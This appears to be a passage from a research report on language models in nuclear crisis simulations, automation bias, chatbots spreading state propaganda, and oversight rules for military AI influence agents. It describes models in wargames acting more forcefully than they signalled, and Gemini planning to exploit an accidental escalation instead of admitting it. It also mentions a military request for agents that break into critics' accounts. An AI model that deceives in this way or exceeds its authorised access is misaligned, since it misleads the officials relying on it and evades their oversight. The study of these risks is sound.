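In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action that did not have to match it. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital, and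 neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which the model reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Actions more forceful than the signal | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Actions less forceful than the signal | 11% | 15% | 26% |

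At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. But once it moved to nuclear demonstrations, threats and strikes, most of its actions were more forceful than it had signalled. Its opponents could see its last five signals and actions but did not adjust.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of them it acted with restraint for 18 turns and then launched several tactical nuclear strikes, just after its opponent had predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's safety training sets a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat can overcome. But the scenarios with deadlines were alarming in other ways too, so Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect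 of the deadline from that of the scenario.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical strike or higher. Payne calls this nuclear use, but two of the higher options are threats against cities, so the share of games with actual strikes may be lower. After an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

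Payne was struck that no model ever chose any of the eight conciliatory options, such as proposing a ceasefire, but the game's rules make this less surprising. After every turn, the side with the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities also gained much less territory until one side had crossed the threshold of nuclear use, so players had a reason to cross it to make such threats more effective. The models were given only verbal descriptions of their options, but they could see the territory change from turn to turn.

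The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, allies would defect if the player backed down. The two leaders also resemble characters from a Cold War novel. One is a young, Harvard-educated president who fears looking weak, and the other is an unpredictable party leader of humble origins. A model trained on decades of writing about such confrontations may be continuing a familiar story.

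Payne answers that a recognisable setting lets the models draw on relevant knowledge. He also points out that all three models played both sides and still behaved in distinct ways, so the historical cues cannot have determined the outcome. This explains well why the setting does not account for the differences between models, but it does not address whether the setting made all of them more aggressive.

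### Asking the same question again

A model's advice is less useful if it changes each time someone asks the same question. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) tested five models that answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Each model's recommendations varied far more than rewording could explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, and GPT-4 was the least consistent. The models were more consistent when they had to respond to a specific incident, perhaps because an incident leaves fewer reasonable choices.

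The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, tested seven models with multiple-choice questions. Its *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) used 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they advised the United States or Britain.

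*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a newer test from CSIS and the company Scale AI, focuses on nuclear policy. It has 151 scenarios, with versions that vary the country and some of the wording. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

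The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of answers. They recommended nuclear threats more often, between 8 and 22 per cent of the time depending on the model. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 the figure was 42 per cent. An official who asked that model the same question twice could easily be advised to make a nuclear threat the first time and to do something much milder the second.

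A model that answers consistently is not necessarily restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer all five times on 72 per cent of the escalation prompts, the highest share of any model, and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' choices also depended on which country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This is nearly the reverse of the earlier benchmark, in which models were most aggressive on behalf of the United States and Britain. The two tests used different questions and different models, so neither is necessarily wrong, but a government could not safely use one to predict how a model would behave in the other's scenarios. Jensen and colleagues add that some differences between countries may reflect real policy, since Pakistan, for example,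 threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

Wording had a smaller effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often. The increase was 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

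Both this test and Payne's games included GPT-5.2, which allows a rough comparison. In this test it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of answers, but in Payne's games it reached the level of a tactical strike in every game with a deadline. Part of the gap arises because a game gives a model more chances to choose a strike. But with a 2 per cent chance on each turn, a model would choose nuclear use at least once in only about 26 per cent of 15-turn games. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the rules, the scenarios and the opponent's behaviour.

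### From a game to a government

In all of these games, the model's choices take effect without human approval. Governments are more likely to use a model as an adviser, as Rivera and colleagues expect. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A minister can reject a recommendation, ask for another or telephone a rival government. The rates in these studies therefore measure, at most, how often a model would recommend an action, not how often officials would follow the recommendation. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials who approve advice with little thought would in effect let the model decide.

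Multiple-choice menus could also distort what models recommend. Four of the five escalation options in the CSIS test involve force. None lets the model make a conditional offer, consult allies, send a private signal or ask for more information, though a sensible adviser would often suggest one of these first. Jensen and colleagues argue that military planners also give leaders several courses of action to compare, and that fixed options make answers easy to match across repeated runs.

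They also tested the objection by rerunning a small sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 answers in the other areas. The two experts who had written the scenarios then compared the alternatives from these 40 answers with the original options. For 28 of them, at least one expert matched the alternative to the answer the model usually gave. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the model's usual answer and four were more forceful.

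The menu therefore seems to make models look somewhat more forceful than they are, but it doesn't create the tendency by itself. The evidence on escalation is thin because it comes from only eight prompts. The arms control sample was even smaller. There, models rejected the menu in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed conditional cooperation.

Most of these studies also lack a human comparison, so it is unclear whether a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of answers is reckless or is what experienced officials would advise in the same hard cases. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the main exception. It had national-security experts and language models play a two-move war game about a conflict between the United States and China. The experts and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest.

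The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the number of actions they chose and how aggressive those actions were depended partly on the researchers' method. Sometimes a model wrote out a discussion among team members before choosing, and sometimes it only stated what the team would do. The invented discussions contained little real exchange between the players, and the models could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and preferences. A single model that simulates a whole cabinet may therefore leave out objections that a minister would raise.

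### Where an influence campaign would fit

None of the action menus that Rivera, Payne and Jensen used includes an influence campaign. The closest equivalent is Rivera's cyberattack scenario. Hackers break into systems at one country's military bases, a technology company links them to another country's government, and that government denies involvement. Like a covert influence campaign, the attack is deniable and kills nobody.

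On the first day, the four models with safety training all escalated more than in the games that began without an incident. The difference was small except for GPT-4, which scored 8.7 instead of 4.9. Over the full 14 days, the average score was higher for GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat but lower for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0. A deniable provocation thus had no consistent effect over the whole game. This fits the record of real cyber conflict, but it is weak additional evidence because the models are old and the world was invented.

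Payne's games include something closer to a campaign that departs from its instructions. Whenever a player chose an action at the nuclear level, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more forceful. Only that player knew the change was accidental. The opponent saw the action and had to guess whether it was deliberate, much as the southern analysts had to guess what the bridge rumour meant.

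Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars by escalating lesser actions that GPT-5.2 had chosen. A player could admit to an accident in a public statement, but some models planned to exploit the confusion instead. Gemini reasoned that its accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and that it could use this reputation to keep the territory it had gained. A government whose influence campaign had departed from its plan might be similarly tempted, particularly if the mistake seemed to be helping.

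The comparison is limited because the accidents in Payne's simulations are random, always make an action more forceful, and happen only once a player has reached the nuclear level. By contrast, an agent that seeks replies drifts toward what its audience rewards, and it may do so while the crisis is still mild.

These studies mainly address the last of the five steps from a campaign to escalation, using language models in place of a cabinet. The accidents in Payne's study also bear on the third step, because players must interpret an unintended act without knowing that it was unintended. The studies don't test the other steps. No agent in these games runs a campaign that could depart from its operator's intent. Players automatically learn what each nation has done, except for private messages, so a provocation always reaches the rival government and nobody blames the wrong state. The players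 also have no analysts who could check a false report before they act on it.

The studies also leave out a less direct route, through a model that advises on the crisis. If a ministry's software summarises social media for that model, a campaign's posts become part of its prompt. The rumour about the bridge might then affect the model's advice the way the sentences about national survival affected DeepSeek's. An experimenter could test this by running the same crisis on the same model with and without the campaign's posts in the summary, and by adding the option of checking the bridge before doing anything else.

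## How people use automated advice, and what that advice absorbs

A government in a crisis receives far more reports than its senior officials can read. Decision-support software can filter and summarise these reports, then estimate the rival's intentions and propose responses, so an early error affects every later stage. If the southern ministry's software in the river-valley example counts 400 invented witnesses as 400 separate reports, its summary will describe an incursion and it will propose responses to an attack that isn't happening. The danger depends on how readily officials accept the software's output and how easily a campaign's posts get into it.

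### Systems already in use

The best-documented systems help with targeting, which comes after a government has decided to fight. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. It also cites press reports that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Information reportedly reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Neither account is an independent test of how often Maven was right during the war.

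Software has a less direct part in decisions about whether to fight. Erskine and Miller write in *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) that AI currently contributes to these decisions through intelligence collection and analysis. Rhombus Power, a national-security consultancy, and contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested systems that predict an adversary's attacks. Erskine and Miller predict that more direct use is "imminent and inevitable".

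Companies make larger claims. In 2024 the data-analysis firm Palantir helped make Anthropic's Claude models available to US defence and intelligence agencies. Its sales promise, made before anyone could have measured the results, was that the models would "dramatically improve intelligence analyses".

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is reliable. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to automated advice, using roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

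Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and saw only part of the aircraft. In most of these ten rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its recommendation was right.

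Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how familiar they were with it. Horowitz and Kahn combined these measures into an index and used a model to estimate the rate at different points along it. The estimate is 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, rises to 25 per cent further up, and falls to 16 per cent at the top. Their explanation is that complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge overestimate it, and people with a lot of knowledge are better at judging when to rely on it.

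The fall at the top of the index is less certain than it looks from the figures. The published coefficients give 16 per cent only at an index score of 1. The highest score in the sample was 0.86, where they give about 19 per cent. The pattern is probably real, because simple averages, without the model's controls, also fall beyond the middle of the index. But few participants scored near the top, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

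Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. These rates measure how much people relied on AI, but a ministry would also want to know whether they relied on it at the right times. There is some evidence that, among people who had done badly during practice, those who knew more about AI made better use of its advice.

People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time when AI advised them, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Officers may therefore rely more on the software during unfamiliar incidents, when they are also less able to tell whether it is wrong.

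Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
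| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted for background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the young members of the public to follow wrong advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they had read that the adviser was extensively tested, while the young members of the public made almost no distinction between tested and untested advisers.

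Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion, which would mean that cadets resist good advice as much as civilians do. But only about half of the advice was correct, so both groups would have had to reject about nine-tenths of the correct advice. The count probably includes trials in which a participant already had the correct answer and the AI agreed. The number of trials in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which supports this explanation. The finding about wrong advice does not have this problem.

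It is unclear how much of the cadets' advantage came from military training. They knew more about AI than the civilians and did much better in the practice rounds, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for both. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software gave no alert. Those errors may matter more in a ministry, where software selects the few posts, out of many thousands, that an analyst will see.

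The experiments are useful evidence that training can reduce automation bias, but they can't show how often a crisis team would accept a false summary. The participants were cadets with an average age of 22, not the officials who judge a rival's intentions. They could also see an aircraft's wings and tail in the picture, whereas nothing in a post about engines near a bridge shows whether there were any.

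### Two missile-defence systems

Organisations also affect how much their staff rely on software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the US Army's Patriot system with the Navy's Aegis system. Both detect and identify incoming aircraft and missiles, and can fire without a person's approval if the crew selects that mode. In other modes, a person identifies the target or approves the launch.

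The US Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for its Patriot missile-defence system, partly because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said that training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews confidence in it. According to Breaking Defense, a defence news site, two of 11 Patriot launches in the 2003 Iraq war shot down allied aircraft, killing three people.

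In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person had approved the wrong target. Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, describes it as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

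The Navy tended to favor its sailors' judgment over automation. Several qualified people help identify a target even when Aegis could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might not be working properly. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, using Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels and had received warnings of an attack, reported a descending military aircraft.

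The comparison shows that two organisations can use similar technology very differently. It is weaker evidence that the Navy's approach caused the Vincennes disaster, because the manual dates from three years later. Two accidents are also too few to show which approach is safer overall. But the crews made opposite mistakes, and telling the Vincennes crew to be more sceptical of software would have been bad advice.

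Poorly designed warnings can also weaken human judgement. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes a medical machine that often stopped with unexplained error messages, so its operators got used to pressing P to continue. When a real fault occurred, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses. A duty officer whose monitoring software warned of a possible incursion every evening could similarly get used to dismissing the warning, or to passing it on without checking.

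### Propaganda in chatbots' answers

Propaganda can get into a chatbot's answers in two ways. A developer may include it in the material used to train the model, which usually takes months to affect what users see. Or the chatbot may find it while searching the web to answer a question, which can happen within hours. Search is therefore the greater concern in a crisis.

Much of the evidence concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports about 3.6 million articles on 150 domains, while UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, mentions around 155 stories a day. At that rate, publishing 3.6 million articles would take more than 60 years, so the two figures probably measure different things.

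Three audits in 2025 tested whether chatbots repeated or cited Russian material. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation.

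| Audit | Chatbots | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 | Repeated a false claim from Pravda | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 4 | Cited any source attributed to the Russian state | 18% |

The audits' findings differ less than their percentages do, because a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it. Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links in 34 answers, only four of which used them to support a false claim. In the ISD audit, only two links came from Pravda. The others included links to well-known state media such as RT, which a chatbot may have reason to cite when someone asks for the Russian view.

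The first two rows are disputed. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its method of classifying answers, and for choosing obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. They also say NewsGuard counted answers as repeating a claim even when they identified it as disinformation. This last criticism is difficult to reconcile with the breakdown in The Decoder, which counts the 48 per cent of answers that identified the disinformation separately from the third that repeated it.

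Their own audit collected 416 answers from only 13 prompts, five of them adapted from NewsGuard, by repeating each prompt with four chatbots in two countries. One unusual prompt could therefore affect the results considerably. Their lower figure is good evidence that chatbots do not routinely repeat Russian falsehoods, but it is a poor estimate of how often chatbots would do so in a crisis.

In the ISD audit, Russian state sources appeared in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions and 24 per cent of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian claim. An official who asks for evidence that northern troops have crossed the river may likewise get a more alarming answer than one who asks what is happening there.

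### Gaps that a campaign can fill

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. The links appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, including some about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. If Russia had successfully "groomed" the chatbots by flooding the web, they argue, the links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. Nearly all the links were in answers from Microsoft's Copilot.

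This evidence fits either explanation, because a campaign to influence chatbots would work best with claims that nobody else had covered. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a data void deliberately. Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, also considers their findings compatible with NewsGuard's. Data voids help explain when chatbots repeat propaganda, but not whether anyone intended them to.

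The distinction matters less to a government in the first hours of a crisis, when every new incident is a data void. According to Alyukov and colleagues, a chatbot repeats a false claim only if the user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. They reasonably conclude that this is unlikely in normal use. But an analyst who asks whether troops have crossed a particular bridge that evening meets the first two conditions, which leaves only the safeguards to stop a false claim.

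The failure may also be less obvious than a false statement. Excluding the four answers that supported a false claim, about a third of the answers with Pravda links presented them as part of "conflicting reports". After the bridge rumour, an answer saying there were conflicting reports of an incursion would be literally true, but it could still persuade a nervous cabinet to call up reserves.

Such a gap can last for many hours. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, more than 850,000 people viewed the fake Talarico video from the US midterms in its first day, and almost 24 hours after its release Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were still repeating its accusation. Google's AI Overview also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the subject. An official who saw the citations but didn't open them would have thought the claim better supported than it was.

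It is unclear whether the Russian group behind the video was trying to influence the chatbots. An agent that invented a detail to get replies could have the same effect without anyone planning it, if a rival's software picked up the detail before any reporter checked it.

### Chatbots in two wars

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, many users of X asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether reports and videos were genuine. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, analysed about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and contradictory answers. About a third of the posts responded to requests to verify misinformation, according to Euronews (2025). That is more than 40,000 answers, so even an error rate of 1 per cent would have produced over 400 wrong ones.

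Grok had similar problems during the US-Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War*, by the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, reports that Grok misidentified the dates and locations of footage and gave inconsistent answers in Persian and English. Two governments that asked the same system about the same video, each in its own language, could therefore start negotiations with different accounts of what had happened.

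Many of these mistakes were ordinary errors rather than contamination, since a chatbot can misdate a genuine video without any campaign's involvement. An outside observer may struggle to tell the two apart. If a ministry's software labels old footage as new, its analysts may conclude that the rival is deceiving them when the fault is in their own system.

### Systems with vetted sources

A classified system could avoid much of this by searching only approved sources, such as diplomatic cables, satellite images and trusted news agencies. The data-void explanation depends on a chatbot searching the open web, so it does not apply directly to such a system. If asked about an incursion, the system might reply that it had no confirmed report of one, which would be accurate and useful.

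But the separation is unlikely to be complete. A ministry that wants to know what the public believes has to monitor social media, where the campaign operates. A trusted news agency may report that residents are fleeing because of a rumour, and a careless summary might leave out the word "rumour". Blocking known propaganda sites would not always help. In the ISD audit, ChatGPT's answers to questions in Italian, Spanish and German cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had republished.

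Better sources could also make the remaining errors harder to catch. A review of earlier experiments, which Kahn and colleagues cite in their study of cadets, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a ministry's system assesses 1,000 routine reports a year and gets 3 per cent wrong. It also assesses ten reports from the first hours of crises, when good sources are scarce, and gets 40 per cent wrong. Its accuracy over the year would be 96.6 per cent. Officials might well trust the system because of that figure, but they could learn almost nothing from it about how the system performs when a mistake could matter most.

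The public audits tested consumer chatbots, so they cannot show how often a classified system would make such errors. A government could find out by adding false reports to an exercise and recording which ones reached the system's summary. It would also need to record whether officials who read the summary asked where the reports came from.

### How software could calm a crisis

The same software could help the southern government find out that the rumour was false. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points out that AI can make messy data usable and reduce the mental load on decision-makers, although this also encourages them to rely on it too much for their judgements. As Johnson argued, an overloaded official is more likely to read hostile intent into confusing events. A clear and accurate summary could therefore make escalation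 less likely. The Vincennes is the strongest historical example, because the software had the right answer and nearly 300 people might have lived if the crew had used it.

Faster verification is possible if someone reliable has already checked the claim. In the 2025 war, Grok's answers were more consistent when it drew on Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write, although it still contradicted itself (DFRLab study, reported by MPR News, 2025). ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise found that Grok sometimes gave accurate answers and cited professional fact-checkers. But the replies it examined mentioned Factnameh, a fact-checking service, so they were probably better than average. In the first hours of a crisis, there may not have been time for a person to check the claim first.

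Software can also search more widely than a duty officer. It could compare the supposed photographs of troops with older images, look for road closures and check whether satellites had recorded any movement. Most of the evidence for this benefit is indirect. Maven shows that software can combine military data quickly, but its users in the Iran war wanted to strike targets sooner. A cabinet could use the time saved to telephone the rival government or to give its orders earlier.

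Detection of coordinated accounts has a better record, as Meta's removal of such networks shows. With similar tools, the southern ministry could learn that most of its witnesses belonged to one campaign, but not whether troops had crossed the river.

Suppose 100 real residents had also repeated the rumour by the time the ministry ran its check. If the software caught 90 per cent of the fake accounts and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the real ones, it would reduce 500 apparent witnesses to 135, of whom 95 would be real people. The remaining reports would look more credible because they had passed a check, even though the 95 residents had only repeated what they had read. The ministry would need to trace when and where each person first encountered the claim, and tell the cabinet how many had seen anything for themselves.

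## Rules for human approval of influence campaigns

The usual remedy for a campaign that might depart from its instructions is to have a person approve what it publishes. The United States has published more than most countries about how its forces do this. Its published documents are good evidence of the rules officials are supposed to follow, but much weaker evidence of whether they follow them when they are busy.

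### From objective to message

American military manuals from the 2010s describe the approval of a psychological operation in roughly this order:

1. Planners draft a programme. It sets out the objectives, the foreign audiences, the themes to use or avoid, and whether the messages will admit to coming from the United States. The Secretary of Defense approves it.
2. Specialists study each audience and decide what they want its members to do.
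3. They design a series, which is the full set of messages and actions meant to produce one behaviour in one audience.
4. The senior commander for the region, or a subordinate with delegated authority, approves the series after lawyers and other staff have commented.
5. Units release the messages, measure the response and propose changes.

If the northern government in the river-valley example had worked this way, its programme might have aimed to reduce southern civilians' support for mobilisation. One series might have contained a dozen posts and two videos urging conscripts' parents to write to their newspapers. None would have mentioned a bridge, and an officer would have read or watched them all before release.

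This procedure assumes that the messages exist before anyone approves them. An agent that replies to other users writes its messages after approval, so at the fourth step the commander can read only its instructions and perhaps some sample posts. The commander can either review every draft, which slows the agent, or approve the instructions and leave the wording to the software.

The manuals also apply only to the armed forces. The president must sign a finding for a covert CIA campaign, and a commercial operator such as IntelEye has no military commander to approve its campaigns.

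### A weapons directive

The best-known American rule on military autonomy, Directive 3000.09, requires systems to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as the Department of Defense summarizes it. This standard is looser than requiring a human in the loop, since a commander could judge it appropriate to approve a whole mission rather than each shot.

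The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* almost certainly does not apply to influence software. The directive covers both kinetic and "non-kinetic" force, but only when the force comes from a weapon system. It excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it also excludes autonomous systems that the department does not consider weapon systems. An agent that posts on social media falls into this last category, and is probably an autonomous cyberspace capability as well.

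A newer version of the directive may exist. In June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed by the end of September, and it is unclear whether he met it. The memorandum contains no instruction to extend the directive beyond weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so even a modest update could change what the directive covers.

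The memorandum has a wider scope than the directive. It requires every AI system that the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. This would include influence agents. The requirement to monitor outcomes is useful because an operator can follow what agents are doing without knowing its effects. In the river-valley example, the firm's operator watched the engagement chart rise but didn't know that the town's residents were packing their cars. How strictly agencies must apply the requirement depends on later guidance, and the memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

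The White House now also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. This is meant to stop a supplier from switching off a system in the middle of a war, but it could also weaken a safeguard. When operators of covert campaigns used Anthropic's model, it sometimes refused their requests, and the company could ban their accounts. Under the requirement, a developer that noticed a military campaign going wrong might only be able to warn the government.

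### What Special Operations Command asked for

US Special Operations Command, which oversees much of the military's psychological operations work, has said that it wants AI agents for influence operations. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a list of technology that the command hoped to buy over the next five to seven years. It includes "agentic AI or multi-LLM agent systems with specialized roles" to increase the scale of its operations. The software should:

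- collect material from the internet, analyse the situation and respond with messages that fit the operation's objectives;
- "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material that friendly arguments can cite;
- gain access to the profiles and systems of people who try to discredit the messages, and use what it finds to target them individually;
- test campaigns on simulated people, and eventually on models of entire societies.

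The command wants this because the online world moves too fast for military personnel to keep up. Requiring human approval of each message would bring back the delay that the software is meant to remove.

A spokesman, Dan Lessard, told The Intercept that the command develops and uses all its AI under the department's Responsible AI framework, which he said requires "human oversight and decision-making". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since examined how closely the department follows that framework, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers the findings. The framework's six tenets come from a 2021 memo, and the GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction.

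The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 AI projects the Pentagon is building. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten positions. The survey shows that belonging to the framework guarantees less oversight than Lessard's statement implies. However, the projects included targeting, surveillance and decision tools, and some were at an early stage, so the survey cannot show how the command would supervise influence agents.

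A request of this kind does not commit the command to buy anything, and no resulting contract is publicly known. American thinking is more clearly moving towards a larger role for AI. CSIS's *Channeling Augustus* argues that in offensive information operations, the audience and timing matter as much as the content, and that agents can help to choose both. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets for attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, a move from having a human in the loop to having one on the loop. The Pentagon told Bloomberg, which broke the story, that a human remains in the loop for "critical operational decisions", a phrase that an officer could reasonably think excludes a reply on social media.

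The experts The Intercept interviewed disagreed about the request. William Marcellino of RAND thought that large-scale AI campaigns by China and Russia probably require a response on the same scale. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, warned that outsiders can easily divert AI agents, so the command risks publishing material it never intended. If so, a rival could cause a provocation and then complain about it. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council expected poor results and said that AI tends to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective".

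### A harmful campaign that people approved

During the Covid pandemic, the US military secretly used fake social media accounts to turn people in Asia against China's Sinovac vaccine. Reuters revealed the campaign in 2024. As The Intercept recounts, the posts called the vaccine fake, although the World Health Organization considered it safe and effective. The Pentagon feared that the vaccine would draw Asian countries closer to China. Jonathan Braga, the general who led American special operations forces in the Pacific, had pressed his superiors in Washington to fight back in the "information space".

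People proposed and authorised this campaign, and the posts worked as intended. No AI agent departed from its orders. Reuters also reported that American diplomats had objected, and that a 2019 order had let commanders proceed without the diplomats' agreement. The obvious risk was that people who distrusted one vaccine would refuse others, or would catch a disease that the vaccine might have prevented, but nobody has measured how many did.

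The approval failed because the officials with authority were judging whether the messages would hurt China, and the messages looked suitable by that standard. A public health official with a veto would probably have stopped them. In a crisis, someone who knows how the rival's leaders are likely to read an influence campaign should have a similar veto. A reviewer who asks only whether a post serves the campaign's objective might well approve mockery of a rival's senior cleric.

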